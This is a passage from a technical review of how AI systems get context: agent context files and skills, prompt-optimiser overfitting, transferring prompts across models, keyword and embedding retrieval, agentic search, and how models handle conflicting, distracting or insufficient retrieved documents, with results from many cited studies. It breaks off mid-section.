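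Neither kind of file changed the success rate significantly. Machine-written files lowered it by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on the new tasks, and raised costs by 20% and 23% respectively. Developer-written files raised success by 2.4 points (p = 0.21) and costs by up to 19%. Developer-written files did better than machine-written ones (p = 0.038), but this was one of four comparisons, and the difference would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

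The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains the extra cost. But they didn't find the relevant files any sooner with the overviews, probably because an agent can navigate a repository without one. The benchmark only checks whether the code passes its tests, so it wouldn't measure any benefit from a file that makes agents follow a project's style.

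*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared agents given no context file, the full file in the prompt, or a set of wiki pages to consult when needed. Over 288 runs on 17 tasks, Claude Code succeeded 53%, 56% and 56% of the time, respectively, and Codex 59%, 57% and 53%. The experiment is too small to show whether the three conditions differ. Khatri estimates that it would miss a 30-point effect 43% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

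In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents lacked programming skill, and a fact about the project would not have helped. In one task, for example, the agent's code had to refresh a login token in advance, but it tried again after a failure instead. One file did contain a useful warning that the project's full test suite takes over 20 minutes. With that file in its context, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished 23% sooner. With only five tasks, this could be chance (p = 0.125), but an agent without the warning can only learn that the suite is slow by running it.

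### Skills and playbooks

A skill is a folder containing instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts or reference material, which an agent opens when it seems relevant. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) counted about two million public skills and tested human-curated ones on 87 tasks, using 18 combinations of model and harness. With these skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved by 4 to 26 percentage points.

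These gains are probably larger than a typical user would see. The researchers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which raises the average. They also ran no control with irrelevant text of the same length. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes that most such evidence comes from skills picked for the task, while a deployed agent has to choose from whatever its user has installed.

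Skills added 29 points in natural science but only 12 in software engineering and 10 in mathematics, where models probably know more of the procedures already. Compact and standard-length skills added about 20 points, while exhaustive ones added less than one. Skills made the results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks, in some cases by prescribing a needlessly elaborate procedure.

Agents that wrote their own skills before starting did 8 to 12 points worse than agents with no skills. Some never opened the files they had written, and the writing took effort away from the task. GEPA also uses a model to write prompts, but that model first reads scored failures. An agent that drafts a skill or an AGENTS.md file in advance has no such feedback, so it can write down little beyond what it already knows or could look up. This would explain why experts' procedures and GEPA's revisions can help, while machine-written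 overviews mainly add cost.

Playbooks are meant to get around this by collecting lessons as the work goes on. The agent in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) keeps a file of which prompt changes helped, which failed and what it has learned about the model it is tuning. It used its accumulated experience to choose a final prompt it had never validated. That prompt scored 52.0% on the test, against 49.3% for the best validated one, but with 150 questions the difference is four answers. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that methods for learning from earlier tasks, such as Dynamic Cheatsheet and Agentic Context Engineering, could also produce better repository files. But stored lessons can be wrong, and anyone able to tamper with them can influence later tasks.

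### Overfitting to the tuning tasks

An optimiser that keeps whichever text scores best is partly selecting for luck. Giummarra and colleagues give a rough formula for the size of the effect. If an optimiser tries k candidates and none is truly better than the original, the best of them will still appear to gain about

(σ / √n) · √(2 ln k)

where n is the number of tasks used for selection and σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the candidate's score and the original's. The formula treats the candidates as independent, so it tends to overstate the effect when they resemble one another.

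They applied it to SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a skill file and keeps an edit only if the score on a selection set rises. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, σ was 0.323, n was 100 and k was 20, so luck alone could produce an apparent gain of about 7.9 points. SkillOpt accepted an edit that gained 0.8 points on the selection set, but the score on new questions fell by 6.2 points. The edit added an instruction to include qualifying phrases, which made the model's answers too long to match the answer key. Halving the noise would take four times as many tasks.

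With Qwen, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points during tuning but lost 3.2 on the test questions. The tuning gain is probably too large to be luck of this kind. The starting score was 62% during tuning, but the plain prompt scored 82% on the test questions, so SkillOpt may have fixed a problem that existed only in the tuning set-up.

Most losses are milder. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimised prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the tuning tasks and 5.2 on new ones. Three of the 12 prompts that improved during tuning did worse than the original on the new tasks. Copied text can't explain much of the gap, since 16 of the 19 prompts checked contained no eight-word sequence from the benchmark. To detect overfitting, a developer needs to compare the optimised prompt with the original on tasks that the optimiser never uses.

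### Moving to a new model

Vendors retire models, so a tuned prompt often has to work with a different model later. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts tuned on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. But when *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) exchanged tuned prompts among 11 models on a test of logical inference, accuracy fell by 1.4 points on average. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 transfers between models improved puzzle-solving and 16 made it worse. In *APO-DD* (2026), which sorts messages from overlapping conversations, some prompts tuned for Qwen3.5-9B did worse on Gemma-4-12B than the untuned prompt did.

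Instructions that explain a task may transfer to other models better than corrections for one model's failures. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, the largest gain from transferred prompts was 27.7 points on HotpotQA, where GEPA's prompts explain how to search. The prompts in *Surrogate Fidelity*, by contrast, had adapted to each model's pattern of failures.

Retuning prompts for the new model does not always help either. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) moved a system from Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and tried manual and automatic prompt rewriting. Neither method produced a prompt clearly better than the old one. With the automatically tuned prompts, the model made fewer errors on the basic test set because it declined to answer more often, but its accuracy fell on a separate set of HotpotQA questions.

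## Finding documents at query time

Retrieval selects text after a question arrives, whereas developers write system prompts and skill files beforehand. The collection it searches may be far too large to fit in any model's context. In the basic version, software splits the documents into passages, indexes them, scores them against the query, rescores the best candidates more carefully and puts the top passages in the context. The language model runs only after these steps, so it never receives a passage that an earlier step missed.

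### Splitting and indexing

The passages are usually called chunks. *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) describes a typical set-up, which cuts documents into chunks of 300 tokens with a 20% overlap and retrieves at most five per question. Because of the overlap, a sentence cut off at the end of one chunk will usually appear whole in the next. Short chunks are easier to match to a specific question, but they include less context. A chunk from the middle of an annual report might contain "revenue fell by 4%" without the company's name or the year.

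The index holds what the software can compute before anyone asks a question. For keyword search, it lists the chunks that contain each word, like the index of a book. For search by meaning, it holds an embedding of each chunk, which is a list of numbers that represents the text.

### Scoring by keywords

The standard keyword method is BM25, which dates from the 1990s. A chunk scores higher if it contains more of the query's words, if those words are rare in the collection, and if the chunk is short. In symbols:

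BM25(q, d) = Σₜ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) / [f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L)]

The sum runs over the words t in the query q. f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in chunk d, |d| is the chunk's length and L is the average length. The constants k₁ and b are often set near 1.2 and 0.75. IDF, or inverse document frequency, measures how rare a word is:

IDF(t) = log(1 + (N − nₜ + 0.5) / (nₜ + 0.5))

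where N is the number of chunks and nₜ is the number that contain t. In a collection of 10,000 chunks, a part number found in 10 of them has an IDF of about 6.9, while a word found in half of them has 0.7. The part number therefore counts about ten times as much. Repetition has a limited effect. In a chunk of average length, ten occurrences of a word count less than twice as much as one.

BM25 is fast, easy to inspect and good with names and codes. *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) notes that BM25 still competes with neural methods, especially when training data is scarce. But BM25 can't find a relevant chunk that shares no words with the query, so a search for "glasses" misses a page that only says "spectacles".

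### Scoring by meaning

An embedding model learns from pairs of questions and relevant passages to give similar vectors to texts that belong together. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the query vector q and the document vector d:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

If both vectors have length 1, this is just the sum of the products of their entries. Real embeddings often have about a thousand entries, but two are enough for an example. Take the query (0.8, 0.6) and three documents:

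- A = (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- B = (1, 0) scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80
- C = (0, 1) scores 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60

A system that keeps the top two would return A and B. Many systems also run a keyword search and merge the two lists, which is called hybrid retrieval.

### Rewriting and reranking

A question can look quite different from the passage that answers it. One remedy, called HyDE, has a language model write a short hypothetical answer and searches with that instead of the question. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) found that HyDE raised retrieval quality from 66 to 81 out of 100 when the user's text was a claim to check against Wikipedia. It lowered quality by two or three points on financial questions and posts from a grammar forum.

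A reranker then rescores a shortlist of chunks. The software computes each chunk's embedding in advance, so the embedding has to serve every possible query. A reranker reads the query and the chunk together, so it can check whether the chunk answers the question. This is too slow for millions of chunks but practical for a few dozen. Ferrazzi and colleagues reranked the 20 best candidates, which raised quality from 45 to 49 on the financial questions and from 46 to 47 on the forum. Adding HyDE brought the scores to 51 and 48.

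### Combining the documents

Lewis and colleagues' original RAG system averaged over the retrieved documents, much as the Bayesian account of prompting averages over possible tasks:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here z is a retrieved document, p(z | x) is the weight it gets from the retriever, and p(y | x, z) is the probability of answer y when the generator reads the question x together with z. The weights come from a softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. In the example, A gets e^0.96 / (e^0.96 + e^0.80) ≈ 0.54 and B gets 0.46. If the generator gives the right answer with probability 0.9 after reading A and 0.2 after reading B, the total is:

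0.54 × 0.9 + 0.46 × 0.2 ≈ 0.58

Lewis and colleagues could train the query encoder without labelling the right document for each question because the formula uses the retriever's document weights to calculate the answer's probability. Training on correct answers therefore increases the weight of documents that help to produce them.

Current systems usually concatenate the documents and run the generator once, on p(y | x, z₁, …, zₖ). The model can then combine facts from different documents, whereas each term of the sum contains only one document. Concatenation also removes the explicit weights, so how much each document counts depends on the model's internal processing, and the model can rely on the wrong document even when the right passage is there.

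### What a single vector can represent

An embedding compresses a whole passage into a fixed number of entries, or dimensions. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit on what such vectors can do. Suppose that for every possible group of k documents out of n, some query should return exactly that group. Suppose also that every relevant document must outscore every irrelevant one by at least 2γ, to leave room for noise. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy:

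d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. The proof is a packing argument. If two queries return different groups, the required gap forces their vectors to be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore can't overlap, and they all have to fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes shows that there is room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d queries.

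With γ = 0.1, embeddings must have at least 52 dimensions to be able to return any set of 10 documents from a million, and at least 3,296 to return any set of 1,000. The largest embeddings used in research have about 4,096 dimensions.

The larger number is less worrying than it looks, because it comes from requiring an impossible gap. *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calculates the largest gap that unit vectors allow. In a large collection, it is about 1/√k for groups of k documents, regardless of the number of dimensions, so a gap of 0.2 is impossible for groups of more than about 25. For groups of 25, Weller and colleagues' formula gives a minimum of under 200 dimensions, even with a billion documents.

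That minimum might not be enough, but other results are reassuring. Wang and colleagues show that if no gap is required, a dimension proportional to k is enough for any number of documents. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) prove that a dimension proportional to k · log n is enough for nearly the largest possible gap, so the required dimension grows very slowly with the size of the collection.

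Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents listing what people like ("Jon likes apples") and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes apples?", each with two right answers. The best embedding models struggled to get 20% of the right documents into their first 100 results, while BM25 was almost perfect. *Latent Terms* (2026) reproduced the pattern.

*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) cites the LIMIT test as evidence of a fundamental ceiling on single vectors, but a shortage of dimensions can't explain why models fail the small version of the test, which has only 46 documents. Weller and colleagues found a perfect solution in 12 dimensions by adjusting the vectors directly, while real models with up to 4,096 dimensions still put fewer than 60% of the right documents in the top two places.

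In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the step that turns a query into a vector. They kept the stored document vectors fixed and used each query's known answers to search for a vector that would retrieve them. On nearly all of the 20 data sets, such vectors could retrieve over 95% of the relevant documents, while trained query encoders rarely retrieved more than 50%. Fine-tuning the encoders on BRIGHT, a set of questions that need reasoning, gave almost perfect results on the training queries but only 15% and 25% on new ones.

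The 95% is not a realistic target, because it depends on knowing which documents are relevant, and no encoder has that information. Once they are known, it is easy to find a vector that separates a few relevant documents from the rest when there are hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Still, the experiment shows that larger embeddings alone are unlikely to fix the problem.

Other methods do much better on LIMIT. Multi-vector models store a vector for each token and match each query token with its closest counterpart in the document. After fine-tuning, one such model found 99.8% of the right documents for new queries, compared with 6.8% for a fine-tuned single-vector model. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when it had the 46 documents in its context. BM25 also has an advantage, but its score fell by more than 89%, to below most of the embedding models, when Weller and colleagues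 replaced the liked items with synonyms. Keyword search and embedding search fail on different queries, which is a good argument for combining them in hybrid retrieval.

### What one search misses

Many questions need several passages, and a single search often finds only some of them. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) used questions that require two to four facts from different news articles. They cut 609 articles into 6,296 chunks and ranked them by embedding similarity. The top ten chunks contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%. Similarity search scores each chunk on its own, so several chunks about the same fact can fill the list while a chunk with another needed fact ranks too low.

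Chunking can also separate a passage from the information that identifies its document. Banerjee and colleagues asked questions that identified scientific papers by cues such as the first author's surname. The paragraph with the answer usually won't contain that name, so a search has little to match. They didn't systematically test hybrid search or query rewriting, which might find more of the missing facts.

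### Searching in steps

In agentic search, the language model runs the search itself. It chooses a query, reads the results and decides whether to search again. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe this as a decision process. At step t the model has a working memory Mₜ, which at first contains only the question. It chooses an action aₜ with probability π(aₜ | Mₜ), such as searching, reasoning, using another tool or stopping. The result oₜ joins the memory:

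Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {oₜ}

The model can search several times before it answers, and each new query can use what earlier ones found. If a question asks where the founder of a company was born, the model can look up the founder and then search for that person's birthplace. A single search would have to find the second page without the founder's name in the query. The model writes its answer once it ends the search itself or reaches a limit on steps.

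In *AgenticRAG*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) tested a system of this kind at Microsoft. The model can search the whole collection with up to five queries at once, look for phrases inside a document, or read up to 1,800 lines of a document at a time. If the context gets too long, the model summarises its findings and the harness deletes material no longer needed.

On a version of BRIGHT with whole web pages, the agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Microsoft's search engine found 49.6% of the relevant documents with its top-ranked result. A single search with the same engine found 8.4%, but that engine favours speed and scale over quality. The best embedding model found 27.8% in one search, so the agent's gain was about 22 points over a good single-search retriever, compared with 41 over Microsoft's engine. The agent used 52,300 tokens per question, 2.6 times as many as the single search.

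On questions about long financial filings, it answered 92% correctly with GPT-5-mini, close to the 94% when the researchers gave the same model the right pages directly. It used 114,800 tokens per question, 7.8 times as many as a single search.

Just letting a model repeat a search may achieve little. In Ferrazzi and colleagues' comparison, the agent could only rewrite its query and retrieve again. It did so for about 10% of the questions, and 53% of the documents it got were ones it already had. It scored about 43 for retrieval quality on the financial questions, against 49 for the fixed pipeline with a reranker. It did better at deciding how to phrase queries, averaging 56 over four data sets, against 53 for a pipeline that always used HyDE. Much of Suresh and colleagues' gain may come from letting the model open and read whole documents, although they also used harder questions.

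Agents can sometimes search well without embeddings. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026) gave agents either embedding search or grep, which finds exact strings of text. Grep was generally more accurate on 116 questions about long conversation histories. The main weakness of keyword search is that it misses text that uses different words, but an agent can make up for this by trying a synonym when a search finds nothing. The scores also depended strongly on the harness, the software that runs the agent, and on how it delivered the search results, so the finding may not carry over to other agents or collections.

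### Putting everything in the context

If the whole collection fits in the context, the system can skip retrieval. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 162 safety questions about three factory machines, using GPT-5.4 mini and nano. The models answered 73.1% of the questions correctly with all three manuals in the context, 65.4% with embedding search and about 61% with keyword search. Response times were similar.

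Loading the manuals took about 248,000 tokens per question, compared with 8,400 for embedding search, and cost 26 times as much. That ratio assumes the full price for every token. Prompt caching could lower it, because the manuals came in the same order each time. If the manuals were always cached, and cached tokens cost a twentieth of the normal price, as on GPT-6.2 Sol, loading them would cost only about 1.4 times as much as retrieval. A company with a small, stable set of documents and a steady flow of questions could reasonably pay that for eight more correct answers in every hundred.

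Banerjee and colleagues also found an advantage for long contexts. In their test on scientific papers, each question came with 11 papers, one of which contained the answer. The model read either all 11 or the three paragraphs that best matched the question. In a third condition, each retrieved paragraph came with the title and abstract of its source paper. The table gives the average scores, from 0 to 1, on 38 answerable questions.

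| Model | All 11 papers | Three paragraphs | Three paragraphs with title and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

The sample is too small to rank the models, but all five did best with the full papers. Restoring the title and abstract helped four of them, which supports the idea that chunking had removed useful information. On the news questions, long contexts scored 26 to 34 points higher than retrieval. That comparison was less even, because the long context was guaranteed to contain every necessary article, while the retriever had to find them among 609.

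The advantage depends on the task. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) summarises LaRA, a benchmark on which long contexts did better at reasoning and comparison, while retrieval was more reliable at declining questions that the documents couldn't answer. Part of that reliability may be accidental, because a system that declines whenever its search fails will also correctly decline questions that have no answer in the documents. In Banerjee and colleagues' test, models given retrieved paragraphs wrongly declined 24–40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13–18% for models given the full papers.

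Large collections can't be loaded in full. The web pages in Suresh and colleagues' test come to about 90 million tokens, far more than the million that recent Claude models accept. Their agent used about a fifth as many tokens per question as Hamilton and colleagues needed to load three manuals. Agentic search is the better way to give a model wide access to a large collection, but loading everything is simpler for a few stable documents.

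### Retrieval instead of training

A developer can train a model on a body of text or store the text for retrieval. Singh, Yu and colleagues measured this trade-off in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026). They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, let them retrieve from collections of different sizes drawn from the same source, and measured how much retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer on nine benchmarks.

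Small collections gave most of the benefit. With one stored token for each weight in the model, the typical gain was 91% of the largest one observed, and collections up to 20 times that size added little. The questions covered general knowledge and common sense, which many web pages can help with, so the result doesn't mean that a company can store only a fraction of its contracts and still answer questions about the rest.

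Retrieval also helped when the collection contained only text the model had already trained on. For models with 728 million weights or more, the gain was 72–92% as large as the gain from new text, so most of the benefit in these tests came from making familiar material available again.

Retrieval can't replace basic training. In the study, it became an efficient substitute for further training only after a model had trained on about five tokens per weight. Beyond that point, each stored token improved the model as much as several training tokens, although the total remaining improvement was often small. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer more for smaller models, but raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions more for larger ones. The study used models with at most 3 billion weights and a single fixed retriever, so its results don't establish the trade-off for frontier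 models.

Retrieval has generally worked better than fine-tuning for adding new facts to an existing model. Jiang and colleagues summarise evaluations in which fine-tuning helped somewhat but retrieval consistently did better, both for new facts and for facts the model had already learned. One reason may be that fine-tuned models have trouble with reversed statements, as Lampinen and colleagues found. Retrieval avoids this problem because a search for a person's description finds the sentence that also contains the name.

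A deployed system has to find the facts before it can use them, and a simple search often misses some when a question needs several. Fine-tuning still works better for patterns spread over many examples, since no single passage contains them. A system can also combine retrieval with fine-tuning, for instance by fine-tuning a model to search well and leaving the facts in a collection that people can update.

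## How a model uses retrieved documents, and where it goes wrong

A system that answers from documents can fail because the search missed the right passage, or because the model misused a passage it had. If "found" means that the context contains a passage with the answer, then:

accuracy = P(found) × P(right | found) + P(not found) × P(right | not found)

Suppose the search finds the passage for 80% of questions. The model is right 90% of the time with the passage and 30% of the time without it, since it can sometimes answer from its weights or guess. The accuracy is:

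0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78

Of the 22 wrong answers in every hundred, 8 come from questions where the search succeeded and 14 from questions where it failed.

| Repair | Term it changes | Accuracy | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78% | 22% |
| Search finds 90% of passages | P(found) | 84% | 16% |
| Model is right 95% of the time with the passage | P(right \| found) | 82% | 18% |
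| Model is right 50% of the time without it | P(right \| not found) | 82% | 18% |
| Model declines whenever the search fails | P(right \| not found), which falls to 0 | 72% | 8% |

Each extra point of P(found) adds 0.6 points of accuracy, the difference between 0.9 and 0.3. Better search therefore helps less when the model already does well without documents. Declining to answer lowers accuracy but removes most of the wrong answers, so it would look worse on a test that reports only accuracy.

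*A unified foundational framework for knowledge injection and evaluation* (2026) measured these terms for questions about combustion science. The search found the source passage for 43.7% of the questions. The model correctly answered about 70% of those and about 50% of the rest, or roughly 59% overall. A perfect search would raise this to about 70%, if the missed questions are no harder than the others. That is still 17 points below the study's theoretical ceiling, a gap the study attributes to the other passages returned with the right one.

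Models can also misread the right page, and better search can't fix this kind of error. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,452 questions about charts, tables and mixed layouts in PDF files. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.7% with images of the right pages and 74.9% with three retrieved pages. GPT-6 Astra scored 80.2% and 72.5%. Tables in financial reports were the hardest. On these, GPT-5.4 scored 27.7% with images of the right pages and 68.5% when it also had typed copies of the tables.

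Search tools often return short snippets, and an agent has to open a document to read the rest. Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, found that agents sometimes answered from the snippets alone. Forcing them to read something first raised accuracy by 14.9 to 19.9 points in the cases where they would otherwise have skipped reading. Giving a model more room to reason didn't necessarily make it read more.

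### Documents that contradict the weights

A retrieved document may contradict what the model learned in training. The model should follow the document if the world has changed since then, but not if the document is mistaken. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested models on cases where either the document or the model's own answer was right, but not both. When only the document was right, GPT-4o and Claude Opus both followed it about 90% of the time. When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o still followed the document 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%.

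Newer models also defer heavily to documents. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions, mostly about creative works, each preceded by one sentence stating a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Without that sentence, they had answered only 52% and 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases the false answer did not replace a correct one. But even in a version that restated each model's earlier answer, they abandoned correct answers 93.2% and 98.2% of the time.

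When the model had given its own answer in an earlier turn, the rates fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. Claude switched to the document's answer on 95.3% of the obscure facts but 71.7% of the well-known ones. Instructions had the largest effect. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, Claude followed the document 7.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 6.1%. The open models Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 still followed it 51% and 71% of the time. Every document was false, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same instruction would make a model reject a correct update.

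Earlier studies disagreed about how often models keep their trained answer when a document contradicts it. In one, models kept their answer about 47% of the time, while in another they followed the document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to how the researchers made the false documents. The first study swapped one name in an existing passage, which left details that didn't fit the new name. The second used fluent passages written to support the false answer. This explanation is plausible, but his experiment didn't test it because it used only single sentences.

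*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were least likely to change their answers to match the text they were given when the facts change over time or are in dispute. This is a problem because changing facts are a main reason to use retrieval. Among the mostly stable facts in Jeripity Venkata's test, popularity predicted resistance to the text, but the number of edits to the subject's Wikidata entry did not.

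In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found that such conflicts have little effect on tasks that need hardly any knowledge, but seriously harm performance on tasks that need a lot. According to Jeripity Venkata's summary, GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it was supposed to answer from its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the context contained a plausible contradiction. A model that grades answers may also be biased by its own knowledge, so an evaluation of a retrieval system on recent facts could penalise correct answers.

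### Passages that almost match

A passage can be on the right topic and still not answer the question. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how misleading such a passage p is for a question q. They told a model to decline if the passage didn't contain the answer, and computed:

distracting effect = 1 − P(model declines | q, p)

Placing one irrelevant passage with a distracting effect above 0.8 next to the correct passage lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points across seven open models. The largest, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 81.1% to 75.2%. In one example, the question was which film has the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage named "Honeysuckle Rose", while the distracting one described the mistaken belief that the song first appeared in "Smokey and the Bandit II", which a small model gave as its answer.

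Better search makes this problem worse in one respect, because the irrelevant passages that survive a reranker are more distracting than those that rank highly without one. They resemble an answer closely enough to get through both the initial search and the reranking. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found at least one highly distracting passage in the top ten for over 60% of queries. Reranking can still be worthwhile because it also finds more of the right passages, so a developer has to measure the net effect on answers.

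A true passage can mislead a model if it concerns the wrong year, place or person. For example, a question might be about California's minimum wage in 2015 when the passage gives the 2016 figure. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion weights on questions they had answered correctly without documents. A passage of this kind led them to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time. One model, OLMo-2-13B, was misled 73% of the time, and the other five averaged 21%. Adding the correct passage cut the overall rate to 0.9%.

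That is much better than Amiraz and colleagues' results, probably because the test was easier. Wang and colleagues used single claims that stated the year or place explicitly, and the models could already answer the questions without them. Amiraz and colleagues used longer passages and picked the most distracting ones. Real search results fall somewhere between the two in difficulty.

A model can recognize that a passage doesn't apply to the question and still answer wrongly. When Wang and colleagues asked models separately whether a passage applied, the models correctly rejected only 62% of the near-matches. They still chose the wrong answer on 20% of the questions where they had rejected the near-match. An instruction to use only applicable passages cut the rate of misled answers from 29.3% to 15.1%, but the share of right answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0% because the models declined most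 questions. The instruction also lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% when the context contained only the correct passage.

### Position and length

In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that models used a document less reliably when it was in the middle of a long context than at the start or end, which they called being "lost in the middle". *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the set-up with newer models, giving each one 20 documents and moving the one with the answer between five positions. GPT-5.2's scores at its best and worst positions differed by 2.1 points in English, which could easily be chance with 500 questions. The gap was 6.8 points in English and 9.8 in Spanish for the small Qwen3-1.7B, and 6.2 in Arabic for the much larger DeepSeek-V4.

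Other tests still find that position has a large effect in some models. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash was stable at every depth, but GPT-5 mini fell to about 80% at the exact midpoint and Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on inference questions dropped to nearly 50% in the middle. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) found that the effect depends on the surrounding text. Newer models mostly did about as well in the middle as at the end when the context was filled with other questions and their solutions. With the solutions left out, accuracy in the middle fell by 22 to 94 points in the first five models tested at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, and large drops persisted in four newer releases. A model that passes a test with ordinary documents may still fail on a long list of similar items.

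In ordinary retrieval, the order of passages seems to matter less than which passages are included. Cuconasu and colleagues found that arranging passages to suit the positions a model relies on most worked no better than shuffling them. Moving the correct passage to one of these positions doesn't help much if a distracting passage takes another. Order matters more when passages contradict each other. When Wang and colleagues gave models one passage with a false answer and another with the correct one, the models chose the false answer 38.1% of the time if it came first and 3.9% if it came second.

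A long input can also reduce performance by itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. It also fell when the evidence came immediately before the question, so the distance between them can't explain the whole loss. The study suggests having the model write out the relevant evidence before it solves the problem, which turns a long task into a short one. In *GPT-5 vs Other LLMs in Long Short-Context Performance* (2026), accuracy at detecting depression fell to 50–53% above about 70,000 tokens, although the "lost in the middle" problem had largely gone.

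The strongest models now do almost as well reading a whole long document as reading only the relevant pages. In Sourati and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 79.1% when it read every page, 81.7% with only the right pages and 74.9% with three retrieved pages. The open model MUSE Glimmer 30B scored 73.9% with the right pages but only 53.2% with all of them. The researchers split documents longer than eight pages into batches and had the model combine its findings, so these figures don't show how well models handle hundreds of pages in a single context.

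### Evidence that does not settle the question

Retrieved documents often contain only part of what the model needs. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible, definite answer. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the sentence "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so someone can check sufficiency without knowing the correct answer. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency, it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

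The researchers used this classifier to sort the questions in three benchmarks. When the context was insufficient, the models of the time still answered 35–62% of the questions correctly. They had learned some answers in training, guessed the answers to some yes-or-no questions, and filled in a missing step in others. P(right | not found) can therefore be well above zero, and a model that declined whenever the context was insufficient would lose many correct answers.

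Adding documents also made the models decline to answer less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents but only 18.6% with them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the documents answered some of the questions. But when the context was insufficient, the models gave many wrong answers instead of declining. Joren and colleagues used the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence together to decide when it should answer, which raised the share of its answers that were correct by 2–10%.

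### Search tools that can decline

An ordinary search tool returns its best matches even if none is relevant, so a failed search looks the same as a successful one. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) took 557 questions and deleted the Wikipedia articles with the answers from an index of 21 million passages. They then compared an ordinary search tool with one that returned a message saying that it had found nothing reliable and that the index might lack the information.

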